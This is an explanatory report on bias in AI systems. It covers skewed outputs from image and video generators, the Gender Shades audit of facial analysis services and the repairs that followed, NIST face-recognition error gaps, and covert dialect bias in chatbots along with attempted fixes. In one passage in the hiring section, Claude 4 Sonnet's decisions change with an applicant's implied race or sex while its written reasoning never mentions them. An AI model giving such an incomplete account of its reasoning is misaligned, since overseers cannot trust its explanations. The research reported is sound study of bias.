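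Historical prompts also require facts that a language model may lack. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, asked for pictures of people who took part in real events. They checked whether each picture correctly included or left out each of seven racial groups. DALL-E 3 was right 65% of the time without a diversity instruction, and 57% and 56% with two different ones. When a language model first consulted Wikipedia and added what it found to the prompt, accuracy rose to 69% with either instruction. When the language model supplied facts without Wikipedia, accuracy was 66% with one instruction and 61% with the other, which was still below the 65% achieved with no diversity instruction.

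### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Two years after critics complained that Gemini would not draw white people, Google's image model drew almost only white people when given neutral prompts. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested the January 2026 versions of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Each model generated 400 pictures per prompt for four prompts: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", all followed by "photorealistic". Face-analysis software classified 96% of the people from Gemini and 97% of those from GPT as white. It classified nobody in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian.

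Women made up 94% of the people in Gemini's images and 29% of those in GPT's. GPT's share varied widely with the prompt's wording, from under 1% for "a human being" to 73% for "someone". Balestri used both models through their developer interfaces, so the consumer apps may behave differently. The software's racial labels are also crude. It labeled nearly everyone in both sets of images white, although the people in Gemini's images had noticeably darker skin on average than those in GPT's.

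A plain request for diversity can push a generator to the opposite extreme. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested five generators on five occupations, with and without diversity instructions in the prompt, and had people label the pictures. The table shows some of the largest changes and one that went the other way.

| Generator and occupation | Women, before → after | White people, before → after |
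|---|---|---|
| Grok-2, software engineer | 0% → 100% | 90% → 0% |
| Grok-2, chief executive | 0% → 100% | 90% → 30% |
| Imagen 4, software engineer | 0% → 90% | 100% → 10% |
| Imagen 4, chief executive | 50% → 90% | 100% → 0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, nurse | 100% → 100% | 100% → 0% |
| FLUX.1-dev, chief executive | 56% → 33% | 100% → 60% |

Each percentage comes from at most ten pictures, so the FLUX result could easily be chance. The most extreme results are unlikely to be chance, because a generator that drew women half the time would produce ten women in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

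Video generators show similar patterns. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's Sora showed secretaries only as women. In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), Sun, Saxon and colleagues made 3,660 five-second clips and measured how closely those for 17 occupations resembled reference clips of men, women, Black Americans and white Americans. The more men an occupation employs, the more its clips resembled the reference clips of men (correlation 0.93).

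An added instruction against bias shifted the clips towards women and Black people, whichever way they had leaned before. This reduced the bias for jobs such as engineer but increased it for nurses and primary school teachers, whose clips already leaned towards women. Clips of janitors and postal workers went from leaning slightly towards white people to leaning towards Black people. These figures are measures of resemblance, not counts of people. For example, human viewers saw a man in more than 27 of 30 clips of doctors, while the resemblance measure showed at most a moderate lean, possibly because work clothes affected it.

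### What a single picture can prove

Companies have responded very differently to evidence of bias. Google apologised and paused its feature, while Playground AI disputed the evidence. An Asian student at MIT had asked Playground AI's image-editing tool for a professional LinkedIn photo and got back a white face with blue eyes. The company's chief executive asked the Boston Globe whether rolling a 1 on a die once would show that the die was biased. Luu recounts the incident and addresses this question in *A discussion of discussions on AI bias*.

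The chief executive had a point about neutral prompts. GPT Image 1.5 drew women for 36% of the "a person" prompts, so it favours men, but more than a third of one-picture tests would suggest that it favours women. With 400 pictures, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

But the student had supplied a photo, and a correct edit would have kept the face. Luu compares the result to a garage's chatbot booking an oil change for a customer who asked for winter tyres, which anyone would call a bug without asking for a larger sample. Luu, who is Vietnamese American, also repeated the request. The tool usually turned a pale winter photo into a white person and a darker summer photo into a South Asian or African person, so the student's result was not an isolated error. Showing that the tool treats Asian people worse than others would require running the same test on many faces of every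 race.

A single picture can prove an error when the prompt allows only one kind of answer, but proving a demographic skew takes hundreds of pictures. In a March post on Adobe's forum, *I can't get white people*, Jonas36332540k23q (2026) reported such an error after asking for a young white couple and getting Indian people. An Adobe community manager said it looked like a "prompt limitation", although the prompt had apparently specified what the user wanted.

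### Which mix a generator should show

In many cases, an explicit request or the historical record determines whom an image generator should show. Neither does for a prompt like "a firefighter", and the same pictures can look fair or badly biased depending on the demographic target. The table compares three results from Gupta and Brown with two possible targets, the US workforce and an even split.

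| Occupation | Women in the workforce | Women in the pictures | Gap from workforce, points | Gap from an even split, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 8% | 0–6% | 2–8 | 44–50 |
| Scientist | 48% | 1–18% | 30–47 | 32–49 |
| Hair stylist | 92% | about 30–48% | 44–62 | 2–20 |

The best argument for matching the real population is that pictures inform people. A generator that shows firefighters as half women gives a false impression of the job and may hide a problem that someone wants to fix. Official statistics also give testers a standard that doesn't depend on their own preferences. But it is hard to choose which population to match. OpenAI promised to reflect the world's population, which is about half women, but its own example was "firefighter", a job in which women are rare. Its pictures of firefighters could not match both the world's population and the fire service.

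Supporters of an even mix reply that today's workforce partly reflects past exclusion. Raza and colleagues argue that skewed pictures of professions reinforce stereotypes and shape what people expect. If a generator copies the current share of women, a girl who asks for pictures of firefighters will rarely see a woman, which may help keep women rare in the job. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) tested 50 images for each of 30 professions against a 1:1 ratio and found that none of the four models did clearly better than the others. For race, the even share depends on how many groups are counted. Raza and colleagues used three, Friedrich and colleagues four and Wan and colleagues seven, so an even share for Black people could be from 14% to 33%.

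The third view is that the choice belongs to the user, who knows what the picture is for. An advertiser in Kentucky and a teacher in Lagos may type the same words but need pictures of different people, and no global formula can serve both. Google moved towards this view when it brought the feature back, promising users that "you remain in control of the creative process". *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) describes a tool that goes much further, charting the ethnicity, gender and age of the people in a batch of pictures and letting the user change the mix with sliders or even it out with a button.

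This is the strongest of the three positions when the user has a preference, and it avoids the secrecy of OpenAI's added words. But someone who types "a doctor" and takes the first picture has expressed no preference about race or sex, so the company still has to choose a default.

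## Facial analysis services: retraining after the Gender Shades audit

A program that labels faces as male or female can be wrong, whereas an image generator asked for "a firefighter" has no single correct answer. Testers can therefore count the labelling program's errors for each group, and its maker can retrain it to reduce them. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii released new versions of such programs in 2018, after an outside audit, Gender Shades, found that theirs misclassified between a fifth and just over a third of darker-skinned women. Errors fell sharply on this task, but software that recognises individual people continued to make many more mistakes about some groups than others.

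### The 2017 audit

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested the gender classification that IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (under its Face++ brand) sold as part of their facial analysis services. They ran the tests in April and May 2017. A developer's app sends a photo to the company's servers and gets back the label "male" or "female", so any errors pass into products that the company may never see.

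Lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one standard collection of test photos and 86% of another, so a service could do well on either while failing on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with a high share of women in parliament. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. Types one to three counted as lighter and types four to six as darker. The four subgroups, which combined skin type and gender, ranged from 21% of the collection (darker women) to 30% (lighter men). The auditors used only two genders because the services did, and judged each person's gender from their name, title and appearance.

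| Errors in 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

Microsoft could have advertised an overall accuracy of 94% on the same photos, and IBM, the least accurate, could have advertised 88%, without revealing the differences between groups. Comparing only skin types would also have misled Face++, because nearly all its extra errors on darker faces were on women. It was slightly more accurate on darker men than on lighter men.

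Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality explained the differences in error rates, because the European parliaments' portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked at South Africa separately, where the portraits were consistent and members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's service misclassified 24% of the darker women there and nobody else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter women, so a perfect score for them is weak evidence, but the gap is too large for photo quality to be the main cause. Skin colour may not be the whole cause either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the services' training data may have lacked facial shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that are more common among darker-skinned people.

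### Private notice and public naming

The auditors borrowed their disclosure method from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. The equivalent for bias is called coordinated bias disclosure. On 19 December 2017 the three companies received the paper with all company names removed. The New York Times named them on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the results at a conference on 24 February, along with IBM's reply and updated figures.

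This procedure lets a company announce a repair along with the bad news, and sets a deadline for doing so. Naming several competitors at once adds commercial pressure, because a company that does nothing may look worse than its rivals. The audit was not completely independent of the companies it named, since Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the paper appeared, though Microsoft's results were unflattering.

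### The repeat in August 2018

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, reran the test on 21 August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. All three original companies had released new versions by then. The delays in the table run from the private notice, and the gaps are between each service's best and worst subgroups.

| | Days to new version | Errors on darker women, 2017 → 2018 | Gap in points, 2017 → 2018 |
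|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 66 | 34.7% → 16.97% | 34.4 → 16.71 |
| Microsoft | 189 | 20.8% → 1.52% | 20.8 → 1.52 |
| Face++ | 190 | 34.5% → about 4.1% | 33.7 → 3.6 |
| Amazon | not in first audit | unknown → 31.37% | unknown → 31.37 |
| Kairos | not in first audit | unknown → 22.50% | unknown → 22.50 |

The companies narrowed the gaps without making the services worse for other groups. Error rates for lighter men stayed below 1%, and each service's overall error rate fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Darker women still had the highest error rate of any subgroup at every company. Their results improved least at IBM, although it was the first company to respond.

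The collection contains only about 270 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's 1.52% error rate represents about four mistakes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 4%. The test also excluded any face that a service failed to detect, so missing darker-skinned women's faces altogether would not have raised a service's error rate.

### Whether publicity caused the repair

IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they released their new versions, and their errors fell most for the women it had shown to be worst served. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, did much worse than IBM and Microsoft in 2018. But nobody had run this test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their errors might have been falling just as fast from a higher starting point. The comparison therefore can't establish that naming companies makes them act.

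Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not cover, probably improved less than the three companies it named. The average error rate for darker-skinned women at those three fell from 30% to 7.5%, a drop of 22.5 points. To have improved by as much, Amazon would have had to start at about 54%, which is worse than random guessing, and Kairos at 45%.

Publicity may still not be the reason. Five companies are a small sample, and the auditors did not choose the extra two at random. They added Amazon because police were using its face recognition, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos knew about the problem and still had a high error rate six months later, which suggests awareness alone was not enough. But Kairos was also much smaller than IBM or Microsoft, and may have had less data and fewer engineers.

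IBM released its new version two weeks after The New York Times article. Retraining and testing a model usually take longer than that, so IBM had probably started before the public knew anything. The private notice may have been enough, or it may have worked only because IBM expected publicity. All three companies were notified privately, received bad publicity and knew that their rivals faced the same, so it is impossible to tell from their results which of these mattered most.

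### IBM's figure and the auditors' figure

IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker women, compared with the 16.97% that the auditors found. Much of the difference comes from which answers each side counted. IBM's service gives a confidence score with each label, and IBM counted only labels with a confidence above 99%. The auditors accepted the label with the higher score, whatever that score was.

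Suppose a customer submits photos of 1,000 darker women and the service is more than 99% confident about 600 of them. At IBM's error rate, it gets about 21 of those 600 wrong. The other 400 women get no usable answer, and IBM's figure doesn't count them as failures. In the 2017 test, IBM's service was least confident about darker women, so a strict cut-off would probably exclude them more often than any other group. IBM's figure is fair for a customer who applies the same cut-off and has another way to handle the remaining photos, but the auditors' figure is better for one who uses every label the service returns.

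### Fitting the benchmark

A company can also raise its score on a test without improving its product much, by tuning the model to the test. The auditors had not shared their collection of portraits with any company before the repeat audit. But the portraits came from public websites, and the paper explained how to assemble them, so a company could have rebuilt the collection and trained on it. IBM's model evidently did not fit the test closely, since it still had 17% errors on darker women. The near-perfect scores of Microsoft and Face++ could mean that their models had improved in general or only on official portraits. Testing the services on different people, with the same balance of subgroups, would help show which.

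Official portraits are also easy to analyze, because the subjects face the camera in reasonable light. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photos. A developer whose users upload selfies could not assume that Microsoft's 1.52% error rate would apply to those photos.

### Where the new faces came from

In their public statements, IBM, Microsoft and Kairos all stressed the importance of training data, which suggests that they trained the new versions on more varied faces. None disclosed enough for outsiders to separate the effect of new data from the effect of other changes to the models.

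To provide more varied data, IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photos that people had posted on Flickr under Creative Commons licences. These licences let others reuse a picture, but the people who posted the photos could not have known that they would be used for facial recognition research. The person who grants the licence is also often not the person in the picture. If someone misuses the data, a face is harder to change than a password. When a company collects more faces from a group that its product serves badly, that group bears more of the privacy risk, and it may include people who would rather the software didn't recognise them.

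### Recognition is a different task

Gender classification sorts a single face into one of two categories, while face recognition judges whether two photos show the same person. Improving one does not automatically improve the other. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) point out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that many people had cited gender classification studies as evidence against face recognition, which those studies had not tested.

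Grother and colleagues at NIST then tested face recognition directly, running 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from US police, visa, immigration and border records. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by a factor of more than 100. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

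In good-quality application photos, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Dividing people into lighter and darker skin, as the Gender Shades audit had, could therefore miss a large error affecting East Asians, although several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates for this group. Women had more false positives than men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults. The pattern was different for false negatives, which were least common among Black and white people in US police mugshots.

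The NIST study shows that large differences remained common across the industry more than a year after the 2018 repairs. It did not compare the repaired products with their earlier versions, so it can't show how much the repairs helped with recognition. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* quotes Buolamwini calling the study "a comprehensive rebuttal" to claims that bias was no longer an issue.

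### ITIF's reply

In *The Critics Were Wrong*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, argues that averaging the same study's results over 189 algorithms is misleading because anyone can submit an algorithm to NIST, including small research groups with nothing on sale. ITIF says governments should buy only the best algorithms, and points out that NIST found "undetectable" differences in false positives for some highly accurate search algorithms.

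ITIF also examined 17 of the most accurate algorithms for comparing two photos. With thresholds set to give white men one false match in 10,000 comparisons, more than half of the algorithms produced three or fewer for Black men, Asian men and white women. These are small numbers, but ITIF's list leaves out Black and Asian women. For them, it cites results at a stricter threshold, where several algorithms produced up to three false matches per 100,000 comparisons, compared with one for white men.

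ITIF's best argument is that the ratio between two error rates can be large even when the difference between them is tiny. An algorithm from the company Camvi falsely matched American Indian women 13 times as often as white men, but still only about once in 10,000 comparisons. That may not matter much for unlocking a phone.

A difference in false match rates between groups matters more when a system searches a database, because each search involves many comparisons. If the system compares a photo with each of N people in turn, and each comparison has a false match rate of FMR, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N. At an FMR of one in 10,000, a search for an American Indian woman among 10,000 other American Indian women has a 63% chance of producing a false match. For a white man among 10,000 white men, at a thirteenth of that rate, the chance is about 7%. Some search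 algorithms instead keep false positives steady as the database grows, so buyers need to test search separately.

ITIF is right that a buyer can avoid much of the problem by choosing its algorithm well, but the threshold also matters. ITIF found that at least six of the most accurate search algorithms, two of them from Microsoft, had more false positives for Black men than for white men at one threshold and fewer at another. Changing the threshold can therefore reverse the direction of the bias. Grother and colleagues advise owners to measure accuracy on their own system with their own photos.

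### Results since 2019

Algorithms still vary widely in demographic bias. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports results from 2022 in which the worst-served group's false match rate was about six times the average across groups for the best algorithm on this measure, and more than 300 times the average for the worst. The worst-served group's missed match rate was almost always between one and two times the average.

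NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes newer tests in which algorithms search a database of about 350,000 people. The tests compare eight groups, defined by sex and by birth in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa or Eastern Europe. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that about two in 1,000 searches for Eastern European women who are not in the database produce a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly four in ten searches. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

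Part of the 200-fold difference comes from the database, which contains 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women. Having more people of similar appearance creates more chances of a false match. Adjusting for this with NIST's approximate method reduces the ratio to about 60. The adjustment can also increase a ratio. In NIST's example, West African women had 19 times the rate of Eastern European women, although the database held fewer than half as many West African women, and the adjusted ratio is about 50. An agency using the same algorithm with a different database would get different rates.

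In the June talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) describes a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics with a threshold that should produce about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall. Among people of the same sex, age group and country of birth, the rate was about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. A test that grouped all women or all Africans together would have hidden the highest of these rates.

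Critics have objected that NIST's photos are better than those in everyday use. NIST replies that false positives occur even with good portraits, and that their rates still vary between groups. It blames developers for not training on diverse faces and for not training their algorithms to equalise false positive rates. Some developers have reduced the differences since 2019, according to NIST, but the error rates of leading algorithms still generally differ between groups. Until a vendor does better, NIST recommends that deployers set the threshold to suit the group with the most false positives, although this usually increases missed matches.

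### The 2020 withdrawals

Campaigners had meanwhile used the gender audit to argue against police use of face recognition. Shareholders cited it in a letter asking Amazon to stop selling the technology to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. Amazon resisted, saying that society should not outlaw a technology because some people might abuse it.

In June 2020, during mass protests against racism and police violence in the United States, all three large American companies in the audits withdrew or restricted their facial recognition products. IBM left the market and shut down its service. Amazon announced that it would pause police use of its product for at least a year. Microsoft said it would not let police use its face recognition until a federal law regulated the technology. Microsoft had almost closed its gender classification gap two years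 earlier, but that had not settled whether police should have the technology, because accurate software can still be used for unjustified surveillance.

In 2021 Amazon extended its pause indefinitely. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the gender classifier it had repaired in 2018, along with tools that guessed people's age and emotions. In 2023 IBM took a contract to build a British government system that matches faces and fingerprints for police and immigration officials. IBM said the contract was consistent with its earlier promise, which it described as covering general-purpose facial recognition and mass surveillance.

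The withdrawals did not end police use, because other companies kept selling. Clearview AI, for example, offers police a search that returns possible matches as leads for an investigator to check. British forces continued to search for suspects by face, and later had to decide how to respond when testing revealed racial gaps in their own system. A vendor that withdraws can prevent misuse of its own product, but it has no influence over the accuracy of the product police use instead.

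## Chatbots: bias that remains after its open forms are removed

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns to continue text by training on enormous amounts of it. Some of that text is racist or sexist, and early models readily imitated it. Companies have since removed most open bias, such as insults and stated stereotypes about a named group. But a model can describe African Americans very favorably and still rate a job applicant lower for writing in African American English. Researchers call this covert bias. It is harder to find than the errors of the facial analysis services because any one low rating may be correct, so researchers have to compare many ratings to see the pattern.

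### How companies change a released model

After the first round of training, a company usually trains its model further on preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer they will prefer. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In a variant, an AI model compares the answers, following principles the company has written. A company can repeat this training after release and publish the result as an update.

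Instruction fixes are quicker. They usually go into the system prompt, the text that the company places before every conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the abilities and risks of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that some answers to users who talked about suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models. The company largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of its own app while it worked on a fix in training. Businesses that build products on the same model write their own system prompts, so a fix to the app's prompt doesn't reach them.

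Companies also run filters, separate programs that check requests and replies and block some of them. Eventually they retire the model and replace it with a new version.

Filters and preference training work best on faults that are visible in a single answer. Someone who compares two polite replies to a message in African American English can't tell that the model would have rated the writer higher for the same message in Standard American English. A filter won't catch this bias either, because a low rating contains no offensive words.

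### The dialect experiments of 2024

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024, later published in Nature), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted a method that linguists use on people, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. To test language models, they used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", which is translated as "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each text into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "A person who says this tends to be", and measured how likely the model was to continue with words like "intelligent" or "lazy".

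"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" (2024) tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4 produced "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant" as its strongest associations. For speakers of African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the associations with the dialect most resembled the stereotypes of African Americans that Americans had reported in a 1933 study.

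The dialect also affected decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs, such as cook, soldier and guard, and were least likely to match them to jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the words were in African American English and 62.1% when they were in Standard American English. In a second test, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. These figures show that dialect alone can change a model's decision, but they don't predict real verdicts, because no court would decide a case on one tweet.

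To see what preference training changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with its successor, GPT-3.5. The table shows how favourable each model's top five adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Asked openly about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Given text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

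The open stereotypes went from slightly negative to clearly positive, while the covert ones changed so little that the difference could be due to chance. A comparison of two models can't separate the effect of human feedback from that of other changes between them. Larger models understood African American English better but showed more covert bias.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that open racism is easy to recognise, so developers filter it out of training data and train models not to produce it, but that no step addressed dialect. Some steps may make the problem worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that data filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training sets. Reward models also tend to give text in the dialect lower scores, so preference training can push a chatbot away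 from it.

### The same question put to newer models

The bias persists in models newer than GPT-4. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, between January and March 2026. The models answered yes-or-no questions about people in short texts. One experiment changed only the person's name, and the other changed only the dialect.

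All 19 models were more likely to call someone hireable if the person had a Black name instead of a white one, by an average of 3 percentage points. All 19 were less likely to do so if the person wrote in African American English instead of Standard American English, by an average of 31 points. An employer who tested these models only with names would conclude that they slightly favoured Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that companies have overcorrected for names in hiring, the test critics run most often, without removing the underlying stereotypes. For example, 18 of the 19 models were less likely to call people with Black names self-disciplined.

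The dialect experiment on hireability used only 15 pairs of texts, and Törnberg systematically added features of African American English to them. Hofmann and colleagues found that stereotypes grow stronger as these features become more frequent, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary writing. The models were also 77 points less likely to call the texts in African American English professional in tone. That result is harder to interpret, since a reader might find casual writing unprofessional without thinking less of the writer. The hireability result has less of this problem because it concerns the person.

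*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) ran a smaller test with 15 pairs of sentences, each pair giving the same content in African American English and Standard American English. Claude Haiku and Llama 3.2 in particular tended to describe the writers of the African American English sentences as having little formal education or a working-class background. For the Standard American English versions, the models were more likely to reply that they couldn't tell.

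In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the tweets from the 2024 experiments on 12 traits. The bias was larger when a model saw both versions of a tweet together than when it rated each alone. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by 52%. This matters for hiring, where an employer may ask a model to rank applicants against each other. Telling the models which dialect they were reading often increased the bias further. Open bias may therefore be less completely fixed than the 2024 results suggested, at least when the label names a dialect rather than a race.

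Kondapally and colleagues also tried retraining the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the Standard American English version. The gap narrowed for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but when it compared them side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. An instruction to be fair sometimes worked better than retraining, but its effect varied with the wording and from run to run.

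### Instructions and internal edits in simulated hiring

In the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, warnings against bias stopped working once the prompts contained realistic details. When the prompt contained only a résumé and a warning, four downloadable models had racial gaps in interview rates of under two percentage points. Adding Meta's name, location and description of its culture raised Mistral Small's gap to 11 points. The same details produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four of these models favoured Black applicants. Women were also favoured over men, though usually by a smaller margin.

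Karvonen and Marks did not establish why the warnings stopped working. To test whether Meta's praise of diversity had combined with the warning to push the models too far, they deleted all such phrases, but the gap stayed about the same size. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. A likely general reason is that an instruction leaves information about race and sex inside the model and relies on the model not to use it. Whether that works can depend on everything else in the prompt, and no employer can test every possible prompt.

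Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name implied a different race or sex. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

The internal edit changes the demographic information inside the model by shifting the model's activity to a neutral midpoint between groups. If v is the list of numbers that represents the text at one layer of the model, and u is the direction along which it differs by race or by sex, the edit replaces v with v − (v·u − b)u. Here v·u is the position along that direction and b is the midpoint. If names from one group average 3 on this scale and names from the other average 1, the edit moves every applicant to 2 and leaves the rest of v unchanged.

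The edit kept gaps below 2.5 points where the warnings had failed. The researchers found the directions using invented scenarios that stated people's race and sex, but the edit also reduced bias caused by mentioning a historically Black college. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and by 3.7 for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. Setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

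The edit is the most effective of these fixes on the evidence so far, but that evidence covers only two races, two sexes and one kind of decision. These experiments have not shown that it removes dialect bias, which may not lie along the same direction in the model as bias based on names. OpenAI and Anthropic could apply the edit to their own models, but an employer that rents GPT or Claude could not.

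### What companies report about their own models

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) is an unusually large study of bias towards a chatbot's own users, as opposed to people it is used to assess. ChatGPT can store a user's name from the settings or an earlier conversation. The researchers took the opening messages of real conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. They covered 1.1 million messages in 66 tasks, such as writing a story or a cover letter, as well as a random sample of all chats. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the difference between two answers reflected a harmful stereotype, for example suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John. Because answers vary at random, they subtracted cases in which the stereotype was reversed.

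Eloundou and colleagues found that the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% in random chats and highest in open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% for stories, while every newer model stayed below 1% on all tasks. In GPT-4o mini, the model they studied most closely, accuracy and other measures of quality did not differ significantly by gender or race. Reinforcement learning, the stage that includes training on preferences, had made gender stereotypes roughly 3 to 12 times rarer, which is good evidence that it works on this kind of bias.

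The results for race are weaker. GPT-4o's judgements of gender stereotypes closely matched those of human raters (a correlation of 0.86), but the correlation was 0.67 for comparisons of Black and white names and only 0.34 for Hispanic and white ones. The study also could not detect dialect bias, because it kept each message's wording the same when it changed the name and so never compared how ChatGPT answers people who write differently. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. OpenAI has since added internal tests based on the study so its teams can track name bias in new models.

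Companies report on bias at each release mainly in system cards. In its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports bias results similar to those of earlier models, with very few refusals of harmless requests. It reports the same for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. Such a comparison can show that a new model is no worse than earlier ones on the company's tests, but it can't show that the bias is small, since the earlier models may also have been biased.

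A chatbot can score well on a bias test and still have biases the test doesn't measure. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. One question describes a grandfather and grandson booking a taxi by phone and asks who was uncomfortable with the technology. The text doesn't give the answer, so a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. BBQ identifies people by labels or names, and the right answer is often that there isn't enough information. A model can learn to give that answer and still rate a cover letter lower because of its dialect.

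### Why bias can return with a new version

Companies usually train each new model on text that contains the old associations, so they have to repeat their corrections each time. An instruction that worked on the old model may not work on the new one, and they have to find new directions for an internal edit.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured what happens to customers who keep the same product while the model behind it changes. Models decided how much to invest in a start-up, given the same pitch but different founder names and universities. The table shows how much more they invested in women than in men, in standard deviations.

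| September 2025 | Preference for women | September 2026 | Preference for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.18 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.19 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 0.54 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | 0.07 | Mistral Large 2512 | 0.19 |

Every model favored women, but by very different amounts, and the increase at DeepSeek is too large to be due to chance. These numbers would be smaller in practice, because real pitches differ much more than Facchini's applications did. The direction of the bias stayed the same from one version to the next, so a customer could still learn from an old audit what to look for, but not how large the bias now was.

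Customers may not notice when a company replaces a model. From 8 October 2026, Google answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose preference for women was 0.47. Even a dated version of a model may behave differently over time. Facchini sent identical prompts to the same dated version of GPT-4.1 a year apart and found a significantly different overall pattern of preferences for sex, origin and education, although no single preference had clearly changed. The cause could be a change in how OpenAI runs the model, which outsiders can't see. Companies give customers between zero and six months' notice of such changes.

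Other tests also show bias rising again. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) examined 10,000 fictional people invented by each of 12 models. It measured how strongly a person's name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation predicted their class, education, job and interests. The average score, where zero means no association, fell from 0.80 for GPT-3.5 to 0.68 for GPT-4o, then rose to 0.84 for GPT-4.1 and 0.95 for GPT-5. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes made no significant difference. The measure counts harmless associations as well as harmful ones, so newer models' characters follow more rigid patterns but are not necessarily more offensive.

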